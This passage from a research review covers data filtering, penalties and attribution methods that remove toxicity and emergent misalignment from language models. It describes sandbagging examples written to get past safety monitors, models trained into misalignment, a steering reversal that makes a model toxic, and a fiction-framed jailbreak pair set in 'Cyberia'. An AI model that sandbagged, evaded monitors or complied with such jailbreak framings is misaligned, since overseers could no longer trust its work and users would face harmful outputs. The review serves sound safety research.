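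The penalty may have had large side effects because it covered too much text. The cutoff was a Detoxify score of about 0.0008, which many harmless sentences probably exceed. For a fairer comparison with IF-Guide, the penalty would apply only to the 2% of tokens that a classifier rates most toxic.

The two penalties also have different formulas. Korbak and colleagues penalized a token of probability p through log(1 − p), while IF-Guide uses log p. The model computes p from a raw score for each possible token, and the penalty lowers the penalized token's score with strength p in Korbak and colleagues' method and 1 − p in IF-Guide. As the token becomes unlikely, their penalty fades, but IF-Guide's approaches full strength even though the model already avoids the token. This may explain why a larger λ ruined training.

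The most successful method in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, ahead of both deletion and a penalty, kept all the text and put a marker before each sentence labeling it good or bad. When prompted with the "good" marker, the model produced text with an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary training, and it scored 71.4 on the language-understanding tasks.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested a classifier-guided penalty meant to keep knowledge out of a model and make it hard for anyone who downloads the model to put that knowledge back. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. A classifier ranked documents by medical content, and they removed the top-ranked 20% of the corpus. After every 50 training steps on the remaining text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents.

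They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At 113 million parameters, the penalized model needed three times as much of this fine-tuning as a model trained on filtered text alone. At about 1 billion parameters, it needed 20 times as much, though this was only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining.

This result shows that a penalty can add a great deal to filtering without influence scores, so part of IF-Guide's advantage over the content filters probably comes from its penalty. It doesn't settle how a classifier-guided penalty would compare with IF-Guide, because medical knowledge and toxicity are different kinds of behavior.

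### Filtering documents or tokens

Even the test without a penalty changed both the unit and the criterion, since the Detoxify filter scored whole documents by their content, while IF-Guide scored single tokens by their influence. Rathi and Radford (2026) isolated the effect of the smaller unit in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by using classifiers to filter both documents and tokens. Like Glarou and Jaggi, who followed their design, they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related subjects such as biology.

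Training the classifier required a large set of tokens labelled as medical or not. The researchers ran text through a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's activations into features that people can often interpret. They labelled a token medical if at least two medical features were strongly active on it, then extended the label to adjacent tokens with some medical activity. They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole corpus. The classifier uses the context on both sides of a token, so it can distinguish a "virus" that causes disease from one that is a computer program.

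Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models after filtering between 3% and 50% of all tokens, either individually or by whole document. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to the model's predictions of biology papers. The document classifier was more accurate at its task than the token classifier was at its own, so classifier accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The likely reason is that a document filter has to discard a lot of harmless text to remove a few medical sentences.

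The advantage grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering made a model about as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute. Replacing medical tokens with a placeholder made it as bad as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

IF-Guide could therefore beat the Detoxify filter mainly because it selects tokens, with the influence scores adding little. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) consider it an open question whether IF-Guide would beat low-compute token classifiers once the compute for its influence scores is counted. They argue for comparing the methods at equal total compute, on text that wasn't used to calculate the scores.

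Selecting individual tokens seems to matter less when penalizing text than when filtering it. When Glarou and Jaggi penalized only the medical tokens in their 113-million-parameter model, it needed 2.4 to 2.9 times as much fine-tuning to recover as a model trained on filtered text alone, compared with 3.05 times when they penalized entire documents. The narrowest token penalty did slightly less damage to biology. But the penalized documents were the most heavily medical ones in the corpus, so they contained little other text to protect. Toxic remarks often occur in otherwise harmless pages, and penalizing the whole page would discourage much ordinary writing.

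### What pretraining loses

IF-Guide raised perplexity more in larger models. The increase was 4% for Pythia 160M, from 25.84 to 26.77, but 19% for Pythia 1B and 29% for Llama 3.2 1B. With IF-Guide, Pythia 1B had a perplexity of 22.22, worse than the 20.80 of the unfiltered Pythia 410M, which has less than half as many parameters.

Coalson and colleagues suspect that a billion tokens are too few for the larger models and expect the problem to shrink with more data. They could also avoid most of it by applying the penalty later. When they trained models normally and then applied the penalty for up to 800 million more tokens, EMT fell by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9, while perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. A developer may therefore be able to reduce toxicity without retraining from scratch.

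The content filters appear to do almost no harm in the same experiments, but the fluency tests could have missed the main harm. Coalson and colleagues kept only test passages with a Detoxify score below 0.25, so a model that had lost the ability to handle a war novel or a report on hate crime could still score well.

*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, an older paper, found a larger loss of capability from filtering. It compares models trained on about 283 billion tokens each. Filtering with a word list lowered LAMBADA accuracy from 68.0% to 62.2%, while the highest toxicity score fell only from 0.93 to 0.88. The paper's other filter uses a language model to measure how likely certain offensive sentences become after each document, and deletes the documents that make them most likely. This filter kept accuracy at 67.5% and lowered the highest toxicity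 score to 0.78.

Coalson and colleagues may have found smaller losses because they used clean replacement text or because of the test passages they chose. Either way, small losses in one filtering experiment don't guarantee small losses in another, even with a similar kind of filter.

A filter can also do harm mainly in subjects close to the deleted one. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, removing the most medical 20% of the corpus slightly improved predictions of general text, presumably because the model saw more of it. But the filtered models were clearly worse at predicting correct answers to biology questions, and adding the penalty made them worse still. An average over general text would not have shown this. For toxicity filters, the nearby material includes fiction, medical and legal writing, and text by and about the groups whose pages such filters remove most often.

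### Effects on later training

Filtering pretraining text can also affect how well post-training works. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that fine-tuning reduces the effects of filtering but doesn't eliminate them. It also reports that developers may have to choose between a model that writes less toxic text and one that is better at recognizing toxic text. A model trained on little abusive text has few examples from which to learn to recognize it.

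In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether toxic pretraining text could make a finished model less toxic. They trained versions of OLMo 1B on the same amount of clean text, about 20 billion tokens of C4, and added increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts.

They then applied several treatments. Steering finds directions in the model's activations that distinguish toxic text from other text, then shifts the activations away from toxicity as the model writes. The table compares C4 alone with the 10% 4chan mixture. Toxicity is measured on RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective API, on a scale from 0 to 100. The loss columns show how badly each model predicts ordinary web text.

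| Treatment | C4 only: toxicity | C4 only: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 2.60 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 31.0 | 2.62 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 2.63 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 | 2.72 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 2.88 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 2.68 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
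| DPO | 29.7 | 2.71 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was much more toxic, but after any of the treatments it was less toxic than the clean model. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, so developers can suppress it with less damage to everything else. Consistent with this, simple classifiers trained on the activations detected toxic text slightly more accurately in a model trained on 4chan data. The benefit was greatest when around 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and declined at higher proportions.

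The case for steering looks stronger in the table than it is, because the same steering strength did more damage to the 4chan model than to the clean one. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model gave similar losses (2.85 and 2.88) and similar toxicity (14.3 and 13.3). At these settings, the 4chan model was still clearly less toxic on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, scoring 8.2 against 19.8. The DPO result is more convincing, since toxicity was less than half as high at nearly the same loss.

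C4 had already been filtered with a word list, so the clean model is a realistic example of a model trained on filtered text. But abuse is far more concentrated in 4chan data than in the text a filter would remove from ordinary web pages. These results are evidence against removing all toxic text, but they don't show how much to keep. Adding toxic text is also risky if a developer plans to publish the weights, because users can run the model without steering and get the more toxic version.

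#### When filtering makes refusals easier

Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens from the pretraining data made it easier to later train a model to refuse health questions. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse these questions and answer other requests. The token-filtered model refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests. Document filtering worked badly because the resulting model refused other requests almost as often as health questions.

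They argue that this doesn't contradict the earlier findings about toxicity. A model with no medical vocabulary only has to recognize words it never learned and refuse. Toxicity is harder to recognize because it mostly consists of familiar words used abusively, so the model needs examples of the abuse. Their filtered models could recognize medical text in general but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would have had difficulty training them to follow different rules for different medical subjects.

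Penalizing toxic text may have an effect between those of deleting it and training on it normally, because the model still learns from it. In the Pythia 1B that Coalson and colleagues penalized with IF-Guide, toxic words received almost no probability in the intermediate layers, which fits their claim that the method prevents models from forming toxic representations. But they also computed a direction in the final layer from the difference between toxic and non-toxic prompts, and when they subtracted a multiple of it from the activations, EMT rose to 1.0. The model had apparently learned to recognize toxicity and avoid it, and reversing that signal made it toxic.

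Applying DPO after IF-Guide lowered EMT further for all three Pythia models but not for Llama. Coalson and colleagues didn't apply DPO to the models trained on filtered text, which would have tested Li and colleagues' argument directly.

### The largest experiments so far

In pretraining, attribution-based deletion remains confined to small models. Coalson and colleagues deleted documents by influence score only with Pythia 160M, and reported skipping selected tokens only with Pythia 410M. The models they trained from scratch with the penalty had up to about 1 billion parameters, and all were trained on a billion tokens. No larger published pretraining run appears to delete text by attribution score to suppress an unwanted behavior. In November 2026, Matlin and colleagues still used IF-Guide as their worked example.

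Rathi and Radford report that O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of the training text for a much larger model, with 6.9 billion parameters. Compared with models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining, it was ten times as resistant to fine-tuning meant to restore that knowledge.

Coalson and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't yet practical for commercial models with hundreds of billions of parameters and trillions of training tokens. One remedy they suggest is filtering the corpus first and computing influence scores only for a promising subset, much as Grosse and colleagues did with keyword searches.

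## Fine-tuning on small harmful datasets

Many retraining experiments on fine-tuning data study emergent misalignment, because a small dataset of bad advice reliably causes it and the researchers know which examples are bad.

On a dataset of nothing but bad advice, deleting examples by influence score worked better than deleting them by a moderation classifier's score. But on a mixture of risky financial advice and harmless chats, filtering with a language-model judge eliminated the misalignment, while deleting by influence score barely beat random deletion. Much of the difference seems to come from how many documents the researchers deleted compared with how many were harmful.

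### When every example is harmful

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on bad advice about careers, education and car maintenance, using 5,900 examples from one field at a time. The advice came from an OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of several fields, such as health, law and personal finance. GPT-4o then gave each request a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer.

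Before fine-tuning, a judge rated more than 95% of the model's answers to the 44 test questions as aligned. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers after training on career advice with different fifths of the data deleted.

| Fifth of the data deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential (EK-FAC) | about 40% |
| Least influential (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
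| Most harmful (WildGuard) | no significant change |
| Least harmful (WildGuard) | about 47% |

EK-FAC clearly outperformed WildGuard, but a model that gives misaligned answers 40% of the time is no safer in practice than one that gives them 45% of the time. The pattern was the same in the other two fields.

Deletion had so little effect because a very small amount of bad advice is enough to misalign the model. When Paulo and colleagues trained it on a random 5% of the examples (about 295), it became slightly more misaligned than when trained on all of them. Deleting a fifth of the dataset leaves 16 times as many examples as that.

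The scores made more difference when the researchers used them to choose a small training set. Training on 5% of the examples produced a misalignment rate of up to 60% with one selection and 20% with another. A single pass through 1% of the data (59 examples) had little effect. But when the researchers repeated the examples to keep the number of training steps constant, the most influential 1% caused most of the misalignment that the full dataset did, while the least influential 1% caused hardly any.

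Part of an example's influence comes from how well it trains a model to give bad advice in the dataset's field. Models trained on the full dataset gave bad advice in that field about 95% of the time, compared with slightly below 80% for models trained only on the least influential fifth.

#### Checking for circular results

Paulo and colleagues took the queries for the influence scores from the same 44 questions they used to test the models. The scores could therefore identify examples that affect answers to those questions without identifying the ones that make the model misbehave more generally. Using only half of the questions as queries worked about as well, but they tested the retrained models on all 44, including the half that supplied the queries.

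A cleaner check used three groups of questions: everyday personal problems, safety and harm, and the model's own opinions and worldview. Scores computed from one group predicted misalignment on the other two, and using the same group for scoring and testing gave only a small advantage. The scores therefore seem to measure something broader than the effect on individual questions.

#### Retraining on good examples instead

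Emergent misalignment is also unusually easy to reverse without deleting any training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, reducing misaligned answers to 0.5%, but that model was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

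In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) got similar results with smaller open models. Training on good examples from almost any combination of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero, whatever bad data had caused it. For a developer who already has a misaligned model, this takes less work than scoring the dataset and training again. But the developer has to notice the misbehavior first, and the bad data stays in the training set for the next model.

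### When half the data is harmless

Paulo and colleagues also trained OLMo on equal amounts of good and bad advice and again deleted a fifth of the data. The fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful was all bad advice, compared with 96% of the fifth chosen by EK-FAC. Deletion by EK-FAC still left slightly less misalignment, because the bad examples it removed had a stronger effect on the model.

The ranking was very different on Rosser and Lee's mixture of risky financial advice and UltraChat conversations. They used this mixture to check their methods before trying them on real fine-tuning data. Each method deleted half of the 12,000 documents.

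Besides EK-FAC, the researchers tested two scores based on activations. For the first, they measured how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on prompts that bring out the behavior, and gave high scores to documents whose activations had shifted the same way. For the second, they had a larger Olmo model write some replies that strongly showed the behavior and others that strongly avoided it, then trained a probe to distinguish them. The judge, a Gemini model, read each document and scored it from −5 to 5 against a rubric.

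| Deletion method | Bad examples deleted | Bad share of remaining data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 50% | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 50% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 29% | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 32% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 24% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 3% | 0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0% | 0% |

The judge found 97.3% of the bad examples, and the model retrained on the remaining data gave no misaligned answers. The test used 100 answers to each of eight questions. If those 800 answers were independent, the standard error of the difference between EK-FAC and random deletion would be about 1.7 percentage points, so the observed 1.8-point difference could easily be chance. Variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty about this difference.

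This was an easy test for the judge because nearly all the bad examples were about money and most of the UltraChat conversations were not. Even a list of financial terms might have found most of the bad examples. Rosser and Lee told the judge to ignore each document's topic, but it may not have done so. WildGuard's result is better evidence that content filters can separate good examples from bad ones, because both halves of that mixture were advice.

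Some harmful data is much harder to recognize. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) mixed 500 harmless question-and-answer pairs with 250 examples of business advice that flattered the user and 250 of sandbagging, in which the assistant deliberately does poor work on a coding task. They wrote the bad examples to get past safety monitors. Deliberately bad code can look like an honest mistake, and language models asked to remove the problematic examples missed many of the sandbagged ones. The models caught more when the prompt included a forecast of the misbehaviors the dataset would cause, which another model had made from a sample of the data. A model used as a filter therefore needs a rubric that describes the right problem.

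### How the deletion budget changes the ranking

The results may conflict because classifiers and judges separate harmful documents from harmless ones well, while attribution scores can also help identify which harmful documents most affect the model's behavior. The best method would then depend on how many documents can be removed.

Suppose 50 of 100 documents are harmful. Of these, 25 are strong and add 3 units each to the misbehavior, and 25 are weak and add 1 unit each, for a total of 100 units. A classifier flags every harmful document but doesn't separate strong from weak. An attribution score ranks the strong documents first but sometimes flags a harmless document as harmful.

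If only 20 documents can be deleted, the classifier deletes about 10 strong and 10 weak ones, which removes 40 units. The attribution score might delete 19 strong documents and one harmless one, removing 57 units. If 50 can be deleted, the classifier removes all 100 units, while the attribution score might delete all 25 strong documents, 17 weak ones and 8 harmless ones, removing 92 units. Attribution removes more when the limit is too low to delete every harmful document. Otherwise, the classifier does.

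In the dataset containing only bad advice, every method deletes only harmful documents, so the methods differ only in which ones they pick, and EK-FAC did better than WildGuard. In Paulo and colleagues' mixture of half good and half bad advice, the removal budget covered only two-fifths of the bad advice. WildGuard removed only bad advice, but the remaining dataset was still 37.5% bad, compared with 38.5% for EK-FAC, so its greater accuracy helped very little. Rosser and Lee's budget exactly matched the number of bad examples, and the judge could remove nearly all of them.

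Whether deletion prevents misalignment also depends on how much bad data a model can tolerate. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the proportion that were bad. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code it took 75%. If career advice behaves like health advice, deleting a fifth of a half-bad dataset can't prevent misalignment, because at least 37.5% of the remaining data would be bad. A method can prevent it if it finds almost all of the bad data and is allowed to delete that much. Consistent with this, when Paulo and colleagues trained a model only on the least influential fifth of their mixture, about 4% of which was bad advice, it didn't become misaligned.

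In Rosser and Lee's table, EK-FAC removed 191 more bad examples than the activation-shift score but left twice as much misalignment. If EK-FAC were good at picking the most potent examples, it should have left less. The gap of 6 percentage points is too large to come from the sampling of answers alone, though a difference between training runs could explain some of it.

EK-FAC may have worked worse for Rosser and Lee because of their queries. Paulo and colleagues used queries that contrasted good answers with bad ones. Rosser and Lee built their probe on such a contrast but describe none for EK-FAC. Attribution's advantage in ranking harmful examples may therefore depend on well-designed queries.

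### Can content filters grade harmful examples?

WildGuard can also rank harmful examples to some extent. It labelled all the bad advice harmful, but its probabilities varied, and Paulo and colleagues used them to rank the examples. When they trained separate models on successive tenths of the ranked data, the tenths that WildGuard rated more harmful generally caused more misalignment, though the trend was mostly weaker than with influence scores. WildGuard's developers didn't design its probabilities for this purpose, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that a better measure of harmfulness may exist.

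One alternative to influence scores was a language-model judge that rated each example on how wrong it was, how much harm it could do, how vulnerable the user was, how subtle the error was and how confident the assistant sounded. These ratings were less useful than influence scores for choosing examples.

The examples suggest that a judge should be able to do some of the grading. Among the ten most influential, one reply told a user returning to customer service after three years away to claim they had been working undercover for an intelligence agency. Another told a paralegal interested in programming to learn COBOL or get a certificate in typewriting. Among the ten least influential, one reply recommended a free beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience who had asked for advanced training. Another told a business analyst who wanted to move into sales to read about negotiation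 and practice sales pitches with friends, which is fairly sensible advice, so some of these documents are hardly harmful.

However, Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Their grading may partly explain this, because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers, which were graded as incoherent rather than misaligned. They also compared whole datasets, whereas influence scores rank examples within a dataset.

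Kowal and colleagues also report that some harmful examples cause more misbehavior than others. Training on the 10% to 20% of a dataset with the highest scores could make a model more "evil" than training on all of it. For insecure code, the "evil" score rose from about 1% to about 10%. But half of each dataset was harmless, and selecting the top-scoring examples removes most of that half. The increase could therefore come from removing harmless examples rather than from ranking the harmful ones. Comparing the top-scoring examples with a random sample of the harmful half would test which explanation is right.

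#### Harmless text with harmful effects

The strongest evidence that a document's effect can differ from its content comes from fine-tuning on benign text. In *Follow the Gradient*, He, Xia and Henderson searched ordinary instruction datasets using their gradient score, which contrasts harmful replies with refusals. A model fine-tuned on 100 high-scoring examples complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. All the examples were benign, so a harmfulness classifier would not have flagged them.

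In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for internal features that become more active when a model is fine-tuned on bad advice. They kept the features that made a normal model misbehave when amplified. They then searched a million web documents for the text that activated these features most strongly, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power.

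Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment. But fine-tuning on instruction-reply pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did change behavior, even in models other than the one used to find the documents. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the structure of a reply or the phrasing of model-written text must matter as well as the meaning.

This problem affects activation-based scores as well as content filters. The search ranked documents by how strongly they activated a feature, much as the vector filter does, and its top-ranked documents were mostly ineffective as training data. A document could score high because the model recognized villainy in it, even if training on it would not make the model behave like a villain.

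### When the harmful data is unlike the test questions

Kowal and colleagues compared attribution methods only with one another. They used a language-model judge to grade the retrained models but didn't test a content filter for choosing documents, so their results can't show whether attribution works better than a classifier. The results do help in choosing between gradient-based and activation-based scores.

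Researchers made four datasets, each half good and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme political opinions backed by invented statistics, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each mixture and measured two traits, "evil" and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily), on a scale from 0 to 100. They then deleted the documents that each attribution method ranked highest and retrained the models.

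Concept Influence estimates a document's effect on a direction in the model's activations. For the "evil" trait in Qwen, it worked best on all four datasets. The two faster scores that use no gradients, projection difference and the vector filter, outperformed an ordinary influence function on medical advice and political opinions. On the math mistakes, projection difference was less reliable than the influence function, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the bad examples.

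A likely reason is that a wrong calculation contains little that a probe for evil can detect. One of the bad solutions, for example, multiplies 48 by two when it should divide. If training on such mistakes still makes the model slightly more malicious, a score that estimates the effect of training is more likely than the probe to flag them.

Kowal and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are more robust when the training data differs greatly from the test questions, but their additional results make this less certain. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference outperformed the ordinary influence function on every dataset, including the math mistakes. In Llama, the ordinary influence function underperformed the methods based on a concept direction for both traits. The advantage of gradient-based methods on dissimilar data therefore comes mostly from one trait in one model.

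Concept Influence did well more consistently, perhaps because it combines gradients with a clear target. In one example, a model gave a violent answer to a question about getting revenge, and the answer also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. When the training documents were grouped by the features they activated, the ordinary influence function ranked groups involving legal terms, tax relief and food highest, while Concept Influence ranked groups involving historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality highest. Deleting whole groups in the order given by Concept Influence also reduced the "evil" score more, especially when the deletions covered between 25% and 80% of the dataset.

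Subject may be a poor guide to whether training data resembles the test questions. Askin and colleagues built bad datasets for every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). A model fine-tuned on one combination usually misbehaved most on prompts with the same task, and changing the subject made less difference. Misbehavior also transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because the assistant can tell the user what to do in both tasks.

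This could explain Kowal and colleagues' results for the "evil" trait. Medical advice and a question about revenge have different subjects, but both involve telling someone what to do, while solving a math problem is a different task. A developer choosing between a fast activation-based score and a slower gradient-based one should probably consider the kind of task the suspect replies perform as well as their subject.

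### Using one model's scores for another

Influence scores, unlike a content filter's scores, become less useful when a developer reuses them for another model. To measure this, Paulo and colleagues scored the same bad advice with OLMo and with models of several sizes from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families. They used gradient cosine similarity because it was much faster than EK-FAC.

The rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for car-maintenance advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Scores from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement.

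Another model's scores could still be useful despite a low correlation, since both rankings are noisy and each example's true influence is unknown. The researchers therefore used scores from other models to choose which data to delete from OLMo's training set. They measured the gap in misalignment between deleting the least influential fifth and deleting the most influential fifth. A larger gap means that the scores are better at identifying influential examples. Most of the other models' scores gave a smaller gap than OLMo's own. Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B also generally showed the largest gap with their own scores.

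Scores computed with one model still worked to some extent for another, and the best scores for a model sometimes came from a different model family. Model size did not reliably predict which scores would transfer either. Within Qwen 2.5, scores from one size could work well for another size even when the reverse was not true.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, are more optimistic about using a small model in place of a large one. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters from scratch on ten datasets. Datasets that gave the largest model a low loss on a given test generally did the same for a model trained with 175 times less compute. With 370 times less compute, this relationship was weak on two of the six tests.

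In direct tests on image classifiers, attribution scores from models up to 1,000 times smaller than the target predicted the target's losses almost as well as its own scores did (average rank correlation of 0.19 versus 0.21), though both correlations are low. Small language models also selected pretraining text for the 760-million-parameter model, and this text remained just as useful until the small model's training compute fell to a quarter of the large model's.

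The two studies may disagree because Khaddaj and colleagues' small and large models shared the same kind of architecture and the same training data. The models in the bad-advice experiments had different pretraining and post-training, so they may have responded differently to the bad advice. Khaddaj and colleagues also measured how well models predicted text or classified images, which may transfer between models more easily than a tendency to misbehave. A smaller version of the developer's own model, trained on the same data, is therefore a more promising source of scores than an unrelated model. Even this may not work reliably for misalignment, since transfer between sizes of Qwen 2.5 was uneven.

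## Filtering real post-training data

Nobody has labelled which documents in ordinary post-training data cause an unwanted behavior, so researchers can judge a selection method only by retraining. In the clearest success so far, Goodfire cut a harmful behavior 63% by deleting 8% of a preference dataset.

### Tracing a behavior to preference pairs

Goodfire first noticed the behavior with requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. One typical request was for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor. Before DPO, OLMo 2 7B always refused this request. After DPO, it still refused every time when the request had no word limit, but it complied in 95 of 100 attempts when the limit was included. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

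The way AI2 built the dataset suggests how this could happen. Several language models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The highest-graded answer became the accepted reply, and one of the others, chosen at random, became the rejected reply. When GPT-4o graded an answer that followed the user's instructions highest and the rejected reply was a refusal, the pair taught the model to comply.

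Goodfire compared three ways of finding such pairs. The first was the probe described earlier, built from the model's answers to 150 prompts. To isolate the effect of the formatting instruction, Goodfire kept only prompts that produced a harmful answer after DPO with the instruction, but not before DPO or without the instruction. As a check, it added the probe's direction to the pre-DPO model's activations. That model then complied with many more harmful requests, but only if they included a formatting instruction. The direction therefore seems to represent this particular behavior more than harmfulness in general.

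For the second method, Goodfire adapted LESS to use the gradient of the DPO loss, so that each score depends on both replies in a pair. The query set contained the same 150 prompts, each with a harmful reply marked as accepted and a harmless one as rejected. The third method used GPT-5-mini as a judge to rate the toxicity of every reply from 0 to 100. A pair's score was the accepted reply's rating minus the rejected reply's.

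Goodfire then deleted the highest-ranked pairs, repeated DPO and sampled 100 answers to each of 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions. Deleting 30,000 pairs by probe score gave the 63% reduction. The other two methods gave smaller reductions with the same number of deletions, though both had done better than the probe when the fewest pairs were deleted. A small check with ten prompts and a wider range of formatting instructions showed the same trends.

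Deletion had no noticeable effect on mathematics (GSM8K) or instruction following (IFEval). Goodfire's main text also reports no harm on XSTest, which tests for refusals of harmless requests, but the appendix notes that these refusals increased slightly. A possible reason is that deleting only pairs that teach compliance gives more influence to pairs that teach the model to refuse harmless requests. In one of the lowest-ranked pairs, for example, the accepted reply refuses to write a sarcastic rant about inconsistencies in a children's TV show.

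### The toxicity judge as a baseline

The judge had less information than the other two methods. Goodfire gave the probe and LESS 150 examples of the exact behavior, but asked the judge only how harmful each reply was. Harmfulness doesn't match the behavior very well. In one of the probe's five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted reply is a poem mocking a public figure's appearance and the rejected reply is a refusal. A judge might rate the poem as only mildly toxic, yet the pair clearly teaches the model to comply where it would otherwise refuse.

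Goodfire also tried a more detailed rubric, which scored a reply near 100 if it was harmful and followed the user's specific instructions, and about 5 if it was a flat refusal. This produced no significant improvement, so a poorly worded rubric probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the judge still rated each reply separately and wasn't told that the model had stopped refusing certain requests. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, models that filtered data caught more bad examples when their prompt included a forecast of the misbehavior.

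The judge may also have run out of pairs it could rank. In a general dataset, most pairs contain two harmless replies, which would both get a toxicity rating near 0. If fewer than 30,000 pairs had a clear difference in toxicity, the judge's remaining deletions were close to random. This would explain why it did well at the smallest budget but fell behind the probe at larger ones, since the probe gives even similar pairs slightly different scores.

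A better content filter would look for the pattern itself, for example by using WildGuard's labels to delete every pair in which the request is harmful, the accepted reply complies and the rejected reply refuses. Goodfire doesn't report testing such a filter. Its results show that a probe can do better than a toxicity judge, but a judge designed to detect this pattern might have matched the probe.

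### Swapping labels and dropping sources

Many of the highest-ranked pairs look mislabelled, because a developer concerned with safety would have rejected the accepted reply. Goodfire therefore swapped the labels on the top 30,000 pairs instead of deleting them. Harmful answers fell by 78%, and accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly.

Swapping pairs' labels left more than a fifth of the harmful answers, even though 30,000 pairs now trained the model to refuse. At the start of DPO, a swap exactly reverses a pair's effect on the model, while deletion only removes it. If these effects simply added up, swapping would work twice as well as deletion and would easily eliminate the behavior. The harmful answers probably remained because pairs further down the ranking were still training the model to comply.

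Goodfire got its largest reduction, 84%, by deleting every pair that contained a reply, accepted or rejected, from any of four models. Of the 20 models that wrote the replies, these four had the largest shares of their accepted replies among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. The most effective ranking came from a variant of the probe that compared each pair with the 150 examples one at a time and used the highest similarity. Accuracy on GSM8K didn't change significantly.

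Dropping four models probably deleted far more data than filtering by probe score, so this result may not mean that developers should choose sources instead of individual documents. If the 20 models had contributed equally, 37% of all pairs would have contained a reply from at least one of the four, whereas Goodfire deleted 8% by probe score. Each ranking method also picked a different set of four models. Some of the 84% may therefore have come from deleting so much preference data, and dropping four models at random would show how much.

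Combining scores by source can still be useful because a score too noisy to rank single pairs can be reliable when averaged over thousands of them. If one source model tends to comply with harmful requests, dropping all its responses also removes many pairs whose individual scores were too low for deletion. The method only works if the developer recorded where each document came from and if other sources can replace the useful data it discards.

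### Filtering a newer preference dataset

In its earlier study, Goodfire knew which behavior it wanted to remove. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a later Goodfire study, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict unwanted behaviors before training. They studied Olmo 3's preference dataset, Dolci, which has about 260,000 pairs according to *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's summary of the work.

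They used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the replies, then looked for groups of features that were more common in accepted replies than in rejected ones. These differences closely predicted which features would become more common in the model's own answers after DPO, with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect prediction). One prediction was that the model would refuse fewer harmful requests. After preference training, four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters did refuse fewer harmful requests, though they also refused fewer harmless ones.

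Some of the responsible pairs present a harmful request as fiction. In one, the user describes a world called Cyberia where ethics don't apply and asks the assistant, playing a rogue AI, to find a dealer who sells a certain substance discreetly. The accepted reply complies and the rejected one refuses. AI2 (2026), which built the dataset, reports that Goodfire traced part of the loss of safety to pairs that favor compliance in this way.

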